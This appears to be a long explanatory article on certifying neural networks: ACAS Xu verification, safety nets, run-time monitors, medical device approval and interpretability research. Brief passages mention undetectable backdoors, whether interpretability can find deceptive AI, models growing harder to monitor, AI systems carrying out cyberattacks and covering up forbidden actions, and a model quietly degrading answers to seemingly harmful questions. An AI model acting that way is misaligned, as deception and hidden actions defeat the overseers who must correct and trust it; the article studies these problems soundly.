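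With 300 units there are up to $2^{300}$ on-or-off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts with a trial solution that may break some units' on-or-off rule and repairs those units one at a time. Only when repeated repairs to a unit fail does it split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It also calculates limits on each unit's input, which can rule out one of the two cases. After the program had split on about a tenth of the units, these limits often settled all the others.

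Katz and his co-authors also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network, but every known method of finding violations takes exponential time in the worst case. A faster verifier can therefore handle many practical networks and still fail on others of the same size.

The team tested ten properties. One was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft, and Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. A property about distant, slower intruders took about 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the engineers decided the behaviour was acceptable. A fourth failed because a network contradicted the table,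 so they planned to retrain that network.

A certifier could use these results, with two reservations. First, Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, which its developers acknowledge does not fully guarantee a correct proof. Second, people chose the ten properties, and none of them required that the aircraft avoid each other.

### From single answers to whole encounters

Avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the same prototype was safe over whole encounters. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

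One verification method first rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, so running the network once shows what it does throughout that cell. The method works for a network of any size or design because it doesn't require analysing the weights. Its only limit is the number of cells, so it is practical only for narrow systems.

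Bak and Tran then worked backward from collisions. They divided all states in which the aircraft are within about 150 metres of each other into 1,267,200 groups. For each group they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under each possible turn, and kept only the states in which the networks would have ordered that turn. They repeated this step until no states remained or the aircraft were more than 18.5 kilometres apart. The first result would prove that group unreachable, while the second would mean they had found a path from a safe distance to a collision.

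They usually found one in less than a minute. When they replayed the encounters without rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slower aircraft from behind. The slower aircraft was already moving out of the way, but the system ordered a turn that put it back in the intruder's path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's measured direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as numbers.

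Some of these failures may come from the specification. In one case, the system started turning as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. A network that copied the table perfectly might have failed too. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range.

The search proved the rounded system safe under narrower conditions. When the aircraft flew at 305 metres per second or more, the system passed all 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes to check. Airliners cruise more slowly than that, so the result has little practical use as it stands. Between 290 and 305 metres per second, the search found another collision. With the two aircraft fixed at 61 and 56 metres per second, it proved the rounded system safe in about a minute.

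Random testing would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were also converging in altitude, and found about seven collisions. None involved an aircraft flying faster than 105 metres per second, whereas the backward search had found a collision at 294 metres per second. The earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million encounters, and under Bak and Tran's assumptions, most samples of that size would contain no such collision.

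### Checking every entry and storing the errors

If the table is the specification, engineers can also compare the networks with the whole table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. HCAS, which gives turn instructions, uses 40 networks, and VCAS, which gives climb and descent instructions, uses nine.

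They ran each network at every grid point and compared its advisory with the table's. Wherever the two differed, they stored the correct advisory in a small backup table. In operation, the system rounds its measurements to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the backup table, the system uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's. The combination, called a safety net, matches the original table at every grid point.

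| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the backup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a million bytes. The average for VCAS leaves roughly 800,000 errors to store, so its backup table is much larger than its networks. Both systems would fit on current flight management computers, which have up to 512 megabytes of memory.

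This approach removes much of the difficulty with learned behaviour. Developers normally test a network on separate data to find out how it will treat inputs it has not seen. Here the grid has no unseen points, so the researchers trained and tested on the same complete set. EASA asks applicants for a limit on how much worse a model may do on new inputs, and for large networks the statistical limits are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues can answer that the difference is zero on the grid. A badly trained network would need a larger backup table, but the whole system would give the same advisories, and nobody would need to explain the network's weights.

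The guarantee does not cover inputs between grid points, where the advisory depends on rounding. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu covered whole regions of the input space, using formal verification to check the network throughout 304,000 boxes. That study also simplified the problem by fixing both aircraft's speeds.

The new study's problems are small too. In HCAS, both aircraft always fly at 61 metres per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the problem, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. The networks do not save space on the reduced problems. An ordinary list of the correct advisories, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS.

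Such a list would not be enough for the real ACAS Xu. Because its sensors are imprecise, the system considers several possible positions of the intruder and combines the scores for all of them. The safety nets store only the winning advisory. A full version would have to reproduce 120 million sets of scores closely enough to keep the combined advice correct, which is harder than matching one advisory at a time.

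Agreement with the table also does not prove that the table itself is safe. A certifier would want an exhaustive comparison to show that the software does what the table prescribes, and a search like Bak and Tran's to show that following the table keeps aircraft apart. Both are feasible because the problem has so few inputs.

### Network verification in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Most of the leading ones start by calculating a range for each unit and passing the ranges forward through the network. In the five-unit network, with no heading error and temperatures from −60 to 15 degrees, $h_3$ lies between 0 and 60, $h_4$ between 0 and 55, and $h_5$ between 0 and 50. Treating the three as independent gives an output between −440 and 440, although the true range is 0 to 20. The estimate is correct but too loose to be useful. The verifier then splits the temperatures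 into smaller intervals, or splits a unit into its on and off cases, until it can prove or disprove the property for each piece. Graphics processors can check thousands of pieces at once.

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest, which ended in July with 13 ranked tools and 3,618 tasks. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, while each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing. α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck came second, and two researchers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months.

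Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. One remaining difficulty is that many verifiers treat numbers as exact while computers round them, so a violation very close to the limit may exist in one calculation but not the other. This year's organisers had to rewrite the rules for such cases.

The size of a network is also a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. For an image classifier, a typical verification task is to prove that changing the pixels of one given picture, each by no more than a small limit, cannot alter its label. Such a proof is useful evidence about that picture, but proving that a network recognises every runway would require a general rule for finding runways in pixels, which nobody can write.

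### Reading signs at an airport

Many useful narrow systems lack a complete specification. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel studied how far one such system could be certified under the existing rules for aviation software. It uses a camera and a neural network to read the signs beside runways and taxiways. The network could serve three purposes. If it only reads signs aloud to the pilots, a failure is minor and Level D is enough. If it warns them and brakes when they pass a "no entry" sign, it needs Level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, it needs Level B or A.

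*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) treats the trained network as the software's low-level requirements, since a programmer can write the code directly from its weights. Nobody can trace those weights to the written requirements, so the case for Level D depends on that level not requiring such tracing.

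Dmitriev and colleagues' first prototype had to detect at least 95% of signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, in clear weather, within a tenth of a second. They used 500 images from a flight simulator, keeping 30% of them for testing, and about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network detected over 99% of the signs in the tests. This is modest evidence, but the claim is also modest, since 59 test signs without a miss would be enough to support a 95% detection rate.

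At Level C, the developers had to consider 23 more objectives. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues report that they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the trained model instead of the final code, and relied on the system's architecture for the other five.

| What developers must show | Applies from | Answer for the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| The high-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Level D | Colleagues reviewed the text and the images |
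| The program meets them, also in abnormal conditions | Level D | Tests with images |
| Low-level requirements exist | Level C | The trained network counts as these |
| They comply with the high-level requirements | Level C | Tests of the trained network |
| They trace to the high-level requirements | Level C | No direct answer; architecture |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Level C | No direct answer; architecture |
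| Tests cover the program's structure | Level C | No meaningful measure; architecture |

The architecture consists of two networks and a monitor. One network has a 19-layer core, and its developers trained it in MATLAB on images from the simulator FlightGear. The other has a 50-layer core, and a different person trained it in Python on images from the simulator X-Plane. The monitor marks the output as invalid if the networks name different kinds of sign or if the boxes they draw overlap by less than 32%. The developers chose the 32% threshold so that the system would still give an answer more than 95% of the time.

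ARP4754A, the industry's guidance for developing aircraft systems, allows this kind of reduction. Two independent components at Level D can together support a function at Level C. A Level B function would need both components to reach Level C, but no single network can reach it because there is no direct way to meet the last three objectives in the table. The argument therefore stops at Level C, as do EASA and the draft standard ED-324. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the version for autonomous taxiing to later work.

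Even at Level C, the argument depends heavily on the two networks' errors being independent. If each network misreads 1 sign in 100 and the errors are unrelated, both misread the same sign in 1 case out of 10,000. If a tenth of the first network's errors come from signs that also cause errors in the second, the figure is at least 1 in 1,000. Using different tools and programmers makes some shared mistakes less likely. But the data requirements name the same three airports for both networks, and a cracked or faded sign that neither simulator draws would be new to both. The developers measured how closely the networks' boxes agreed, which does not show how often both make the same mistake.

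The monitor also stops the system from reporting anything when the networks disagree. This is acceptable in a warning system if the pilots are watching, although they might miss a sign that the system failed to report. An aircraft that taxis by itself needs a safe fallback for these cases.

### A simple monitor with a safe fallback

Run-time assurance starts from that requirement. Engineers let a complex component control the aircraft but give a simple, conventionally assured monitor the power to replace its output with a safe one. Suppose a neural network controls the speed of an aircraft as it taxis toward a runway, where it must stop at a painted line unless air traffic control has cleared it to cross. One cycle of the system would go like this:

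1. The network looks at the camera image and proposes a speed command.
2. The monitor obtains the aircraft's speed from its wheels and its distance to the line from satellite navigation and a surveyed map. It does not use the network's interpretation of the image.
3. It calculates whether the brakes could still stop the aircraft in time if the network did the worst thing possible until the next check.
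4. If they could, the monitor passes the network's command on.
5. If they could not, it disconnects the network and applies the brakes.

The third step needs only school physics. If the aircraft moves at speed $v$, can accelerate at $a$, brakes at $b$, and the monitor checks it every $\tau$ seconds, the distance $d$ to the line must satisfy

$$d \ge v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

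The aircraft needs about 41 metres to stop if it is moving at 10 metres per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and brake at 2, and is checked once a second. If the network accelerates the aircraft 45 metres from the line, the monitor will intervene at the next check and the aircraft will still stop in time. A real monitor would add margins for wet ground and for errors in the measured position.

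This argument does not depend on how the network works. Even an untraceable, unreadable network with an undetectable backdoor could not take the aircraft over the line while the monitor and the brakes work. Engineers can write the monitor in a few dozen lines of code and assure it to Level A, along with the brakes and the source of the position. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), distinguishes evidence that a learned component does its job correctly from evidence that it does not contribute to failures of the aircraft. Run-time assurance supplies only the second kind, so a network that was useless at its job would still pass as long as the aircraft never crossed the line.

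The US Air Force has used the same arrangement with human pilots. Since 2014, many of its F-16 fighters have carried a system that continually calculates an escape manoeuvre, rolling level and pulling up. The system compares the path of that manoeuvre with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has lost consciousness or not noticed the ground, it takes over at the last moment the manoeuvre would still work. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

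Both examples have a safe region that a simple program can check and a fallback that works from anywhere inside it. For many tasks, engineers can provide at most one of these. Braking is a good fallback for the sign reader, but a monitor cannot check whether the network has read "no entry" correctly without reading the sign itself. The monitor can protect the runway only because someone has put the stopping line on a map. It would need another sensor to detect an unmapped temporary barrier.

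In a collision encounter, the distance between the aircraft is easy to measure, but flying straight on is not safe against everything the intruder could do, and there may be no manoeuvre that is. For a landing camera, the fallback is to climb away and try again, which works until the aircraft is too low or too slow. The monitor must trigger the climb before then, but the earlier it does so, the more good landings it interrupts.

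### Medical devices with a stated use

Medicine has gone further than aviation in approving narrow learned systems. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices included more than 1,200 products by mid-2025, most of which analyse medical images. A typical product marks suspected strokes in brain scans so that a radiologist looks at those scans first.

Manufacturers can obtain approval for a network by testing it on its intended use, without explaining its weights. They state the use, collect cases of that kind, have experts or a better test establish the right answers, and report how often the device agrees. For example, in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides without a specialist whether to refer the patient. In a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics, it found about 87% of the patients with more than mild damage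 and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The authorisation specifies the camera and excludes some patients, such as those who already have lasting vision loss.

A screening test can be acceptable even if it misses one sick patient in eight, because the damage usually develops slowly, the patient comes back for another test, and many people with diabetes would otherwise not be examined at all. A few hundred patients are enough to measure an error rate of that size. IDx-DR has no complete specification, no proof and no run-time monitor that could catch its mistakes. Its approval depended on its narrow use and on the tolerable consequences of its errors.

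General-purpose models fit this procedure less easily. When the FDA updated its list in October 2023, it said that none of the authorised devices used generative AI or large language models. In 2025 it cleared a product that the company Aidoc had built on a foundation model, a large network, trained on many kinds of medical images, that developers can adapt to different tasks. The clearance covered only one use, flagging scans with suspected rib fractures.

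## Whether interpretability can restore inspection

Regulators cleared the rib-fracture product on its results alone. The backup tables, monitors and verifiers that engineers have tried in aviation also work around a network's weights without explaining them. Those methods need a complete specification, a safe fallback or tolerable errors, and many systems have none of these. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights do, so that a reviewer could once again read a system and find anything that should not be there. They are still far from that goal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand of how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

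### What a certifier needs from an explanation

A certifier needs an explanation to be faithful, complete and stable. A faithful explanation describes the computation that produces the output, rather than giving a plausible story about it. A complete one accounts for enough of the network to rule out unintended behaviour. A stable one still holds after the network is updated, or at least lets reviewers easily find out what has changed.

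A researcher might explain the five-unit heading-hold network using $h_1$ and $h_2$ alone and conclude that it commands a bank equal to the heading error. The researcher would be right about those two units, and the explanation would exactly predict the network's output in both earlier tests. But it would leave out the other three units, which cause the fault at −40 degrees. Checking an explanation on a sample of inputs can miss a fault outside that sample, just as testing the network on those inputs can.

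Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, test explanations by proof instead of on a sample. Their explanations are circuits, the parts of a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. A verifier checks whether, for any input in a given range, the circuit's output can differ from the whole network's by more than a set tolerance. For the heading-hold network, the verifier would find the 20-degree difference at −40 degrees.

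Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image networks. When they chose circuits by sampling, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits stayed faithful under all small changes to the image. The lowest figure came from TaxiNet, a set of camera images for steering a taxiing aircraft. When they used the verifier to choose which parts to keep, every circuit stayed faithful. For TaxiNet, this took three minutes per circuit instead of a hundredth of a second, and the average circuit grew only from 5.8 to 6.8 components. Researchers can therefore prove that circuits in small networks are faithful for images close to a particular one. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle leading models.

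### Features and attribution graphs

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them layer by layer. A single number rarely means anything by itself. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each number contributes to many unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Many features seem to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a city or a harmful request.

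A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs a model's activations. A related tool, the transcoder, imitates how a layer turns its input into its output. Researchers swap transcoders for some of a model's layers and then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes of the graph are the words of the prompt, the active features and the predicted next word. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the key simplification, which is to freeze the remaining nonlinear parts at the values they take on that prompt. The influence of node $s$ on node $t$ is then a simple product of the activity of $s$ and the strength of the connection:

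$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

*CLT-Forge* (2026) uses the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' as one example. Suppose a feature for "large" has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for "small", contributing 1.5, and a feature for opposites has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1, contributing 2. If the "small" feature receives 4 in total, the missing 0.5 comes from whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so the graph accounts for 87.5% of this step. If it also accounts for 87.5% of the step from "small" to the predicted word, it accounts for $0.875^2$, or about 77%, of the whole route.

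Researchers report a completeness score, which measures how much of the individual steps a graph explains, and a replacement score, which measures how much of the route from prompt to answer it explains.

| Study | Model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) | One model, 100 prompts | 0.90 | 0.62 |

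*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses a coarser measure of faithfulness, checking whether the model with transcoders predicts the same next word as the original. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, their predictions matched 98.7% of the time on a small set of prompts chosen for the study. This is weaker evidence because two systems can reach the same answer by different methods.

The tools also produce findings about commercial models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work at Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku, by then an older model. The model answered 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to harm features that combined with a refusal feature to reduce the weight the model gave to the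 correct answer as it processed the question. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

An intervention like this is good evidence of faithfulness, because changing the supposed cause changed the behaviour. But the researchers noticed the behaviour before looking for its mechanism. A certifier has to start from the mechanism and find behaviour that nobody has noticed. Attribution graphs are poorly suited to that because each one describes a single prompt. In Creel's terms, they provide run transparency, but the certifier still lacks functional transparency. Even for single prompts, Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time.

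Reading the graphs also takes skill. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states that features and graphs "don't speak for themselves" and presents a method for turning activations into text. Another trained model produces that text, so someone has to establish that it is faithful to the activations.

Another weakness of sparse autoencoders, which Barez and colleagues list among their failure modes, is that dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds can contain different features. A reviewer who has approved one dictionary therefore cannot simply look up the same entries after an update. Researchers are developing methods that compare two versions of a model directly, which may suit a certifier better.

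### Models trained to have sparse circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, train the model itself to be easier to read instead of using a second network. At each step of training, they keep only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit connects to only a few others, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

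The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. A detector unit becomes positive at any opening quotation mark.
2. A type unit becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
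3. At the end of the text, an attention step, which moves information from earlier words to later ones, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the value of the type unit.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. To test its faithfulness, the researchers froze every other part of the model at its average value, and the model still did the task almost perfectly. When they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. But the circuit does not fully describe its main components, which have 41 connections to the rest of the model and use only 9 of them for this task. The other 32 may affect other behaviour, and a certifier would want to know how.

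Researchers studying another circuit predicted a failure from its mechanism, which is the kind of discovery inspection is meant to allow. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and comparing the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 20 words or symbols give an average of 0.1, but in 200 they give 0.01. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket if the list was long enough, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

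These results bear on why nobody has a convincing example of a readable general learner. When sparse and ordinary models predict text equally well, the sparse models' circuits are about 16 times smaller. So, at least for simple tasks, there are readable solutions that ordinary training does not find. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of complex tasks, which capable models may perform in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

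Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and do not expect them to match the most capable models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translator between them at each layer. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other mark.

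*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests how much of a sparse model can be explained, one weight at a time. A program sets one weight to zero, finds the passages where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write a short Python function that identifies where the weight matters. In a model of simple stories, for example, one weight mattered near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice". A function passes if restoring the weight only where the function applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The function may apply to no more than half the text, because otherwise a function that always applied would pass.

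| Model | Nonzero weights whose description held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the sparse models' weights with large effects passed. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. This is progress compared with ordinary models, but in the best case 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description, and a certifier looking for a hidden function would have to assume it could be among them.

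### Proofs built from an explanation

The ACAS Xu verifiers proved chosen properties without relying on an explanation of how the networks worked. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs. Running a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but that proof is usually far too long. A correct explanation of how the model works should allow a shorter proof.

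They trained 151 small models to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models work by giving each number a share of attention and copying the numbers in proportion to their shares. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share by about 3.44. The hardest case is a list such as 21, 20, 20, 20, where three numbers fall just short of the largest. The share of the largest is then

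$$\frac{1}{1 + 3/3.44} \approx 0.53$$

which still beats the 0.47 that the three others have together. If the copying were exact, this one line would show that the model is right on all 16.8 million possible lists.

The real models have small irregularities that the proofs have to allow for. One proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers and derives a limit for all other lists. A shorter proof relies on the explanation even more.

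| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion ($2^{47}$) | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million ($2^{25}$) | 95.3% |
| Check still fewer cases | about 2 million ($2^{21}$) | 70.2% |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values such proofs as a measure of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. They also do well on the certifier's tests. A proof has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out, by assuming that the unexplained part does as much damage as possible. The same methods worked on all 151 models, each trained from a different random start, so a developer could rerun them after retraining to obtain a new guarantee.

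The weakness is that the guarantees are loose. The 95.3% proof allows an error rate about 60 times the true one, on a task that a programmer could write in one line. Gross and colleagues blame irregularities that look like noise, and these get worse with depth. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which builds proofs automatically from a feature dictionary shared by all layers, the possible error after layer $l$ satisfies

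$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and $\eta_l$ is the new error that the layer's explanation adds. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, over a thousand times the error of one layer, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, this method gives a useful limit for a single layer of one type but not for the whole model. A useful guarantee for a whole model was possible when the task was only to pick the largest of four numbers. Training the dictionary so that one feature dominates each unit tightens the limit somewhat. This raised the leading feature's average share from 30% to 80%, but it also increased the dictionary's reconstruction error by 20%.

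### Replacing the network with something readable

Instead of explaining a network, engineers can try to turn it into an ordinary program. For the five-unit network, an exact translation is short:

1. Start with a bank command equal to the heading error $e$.
2. If the temperature $T$ is between −45 and −40 degrees, add $4(T+45)$.
3. If $T$ is between −40 and −35 degrees, subtract $4(T+35)$.

A reviewer would spot the temperature rules at once, and structural coverage would work again, as it does for hand-written code. But a network with 300 units of this kind can need as many as $2^{300}$ branches, so engineers have to use an approximation for anything large. They might train a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, on the network's answers.

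If the tree agrees with the network on 99% of inputs, it still fails the test of completeness as an explanation of the network, because a hidden function could lie in the other 1%. But engineers could install the tree instead of the network, and then its faithfulness to the network would no longer matter. The certifier would only have to decide whether the tree does the job well enough, and could read it to see how it works.

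Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that for important decisions, developers should train a readable model from the start. She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while an imperfect one is sometimes wrong, and its users cannot tell when.

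Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three rules predicts arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they treat young men and young women differently, and can object.

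Rudin considers the trade-off between accuracy and readability largely a myth for data in which each column has a meaning. Underspecification is a problem when the model is picked by chance, but Rudin also sees it as an opportunity, because a large set of equally good models probably includes a simple one. The argument is weaker for a runway detector, because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but the comparison still depends on learned weights.

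*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tests whether making language models interpretable by design greatly reduces their ability. The researchers added a module that represents information as concepts people can understand, and trained models of increasing size, up to 8 billion parameters. The module only slightly changed the rate at which models improve with more computing, and the measures of interpretability rose with scale. This is encouraging evidence against a large loss of ability. However, readable concepts do not by themselves explain how the rest of the model arrives at them, so a certifier can inspect a few parts of the mechanism clearly but not the whole.

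### How far researchers expect to get

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the ambitious target of interpretability that reliably detects most model problems, which he hoped to see by 2027. He wanted the equivalent of a brain scan for models. He expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027 and found it unacceptable for people to know so little about how it works.

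Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Today's methods make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. He still considers interpretability worth having as one safeguard among several.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, because a tool could find most problems and still miss the worst one. A tool that met Amodei's target would help developers a lot. But a certifier has to rule out unintended functions, which requires assurance that none are present. Nanda doubts anyone can give that assurance, and cryptographic backdoors show that it is out of reach for some networks.

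The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems, with progress measured by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside a model when it acted. Used this way, interpretability is something like a flight recorder. It can help engineers correct a fault after an incident, as flight recorders did with MCAS, but an inspection has to come before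 approval.

Lindsey also wants to monitor activations directly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Reading the reasoning they do write down has been a partial substitute for inspection, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties this monitoring relies on are weakening.

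The change of priorities is only weak evidence that a complete explanation is impossible, since Lindsey's reasons mainly concern urgent needs elsewhere. But it means two of the leading teams are putting less effort into the kind of explanation that certification would require.

### A perfect reading still needs a standard

Even if reviewers could read any network as easily as the heading-hold code, they would still need another way to determine what the network should do.

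Researchers identified the feature largely responsible for the wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but whether those answers are a defect depends on what the model is for, and examining the feature more closely would not settle that. A developer who wants the model to refuse openly would object to a false answer, while another might prefer a false answer to one that helps a poisoner. A false answer would also badly serve a toxicologist whose question merely sounded sinister.

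Interpretability has had its clearest successes on tasks where the right answer is already known. The averaging of brackets is a bug because Python's rules determine how many brackets a list needs, and the temperature units in the heading-hold network look suspicious because temperature is not part of the requirement. Without those standards, a reader would have found both mechanisms but had no basis for calling either a fault.

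A more general model needs more inspection as well as more standards. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple. If a general model had a million behaviours of that sort, inspecting them all at that rate would take one researcher about 4,500 working years. Some faults appear only when behaviours combine, and a million behaviours could form about 500 billion pairs.

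Automatic methods would cut the labour. Reviewers would not have to trust the language model that writes the descriptions, because they can test each description on new text, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do. The amount reviewers have to read may also grow more slowly than the list of uses, if a few general mechanisms serve many tasks. For example, a mechanism that counts brackets works on lists of anything. But reviewers would still have to judge a general mechanism separately for each task, since looking for the most common continuation of a sentence might be fine in a wedding speech and dangerous in a prescription.

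### Requirements written after the fact

If the problem is that nobody wrote low-level requirements before training, reviewers who understand the finished mechanism could write them afterwards. They would describe each part in plain language, decide whether it is acceptable, and have the developer remove or retrain any they reject. A reviewer could do this for the pump scorecard in a few minutes. There is a precedent in aviation, where DO-178C lets developers reconstruct missing documents for older software by reverse engineering.

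Suppose researchers could fully explain a runway detector and found that it looks for two converging edges, painted stripes at the threshold, and closely mown grass on either side. Reviewers would accept the edges and stripes but reject the grass, because a detector that relies on it would fail in a desert and might mistake a golf course for a runway. After retraining, the detector would have a written account of how it works, which no runway detector has now. That account would also help with stability, because the next version would have to meet requirements that existed before its training. A reviewer could then treat any new mechanism as a departure that needs to be justified.

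The method has two weaknesses even when the reading is perfect. The first is that a requirement copied from a mechanism will always match it, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is safe. Reviewers have to judge that themselves, and they can understand a mechanism and still misjudge it. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS relied on one sensor and accepted it. Reviewers would need to judge each mechanism against something independent, such as a safety assessment that starts from what could go wrong in flight.

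Reviewers also cannot learn from a network's mechanism alone what it is missing. Requirements written from the finished network can restore upward traceability, which finds parts that nobody asked for, but not downward traceability, which finds requirements that nobody implemented. For example, airports mark a closed runway with a large painted X. A runway detector that relies on edges and stripes would report the closed runway as usable, and reviewers could approve every part of its mechanism without thinking of the X.

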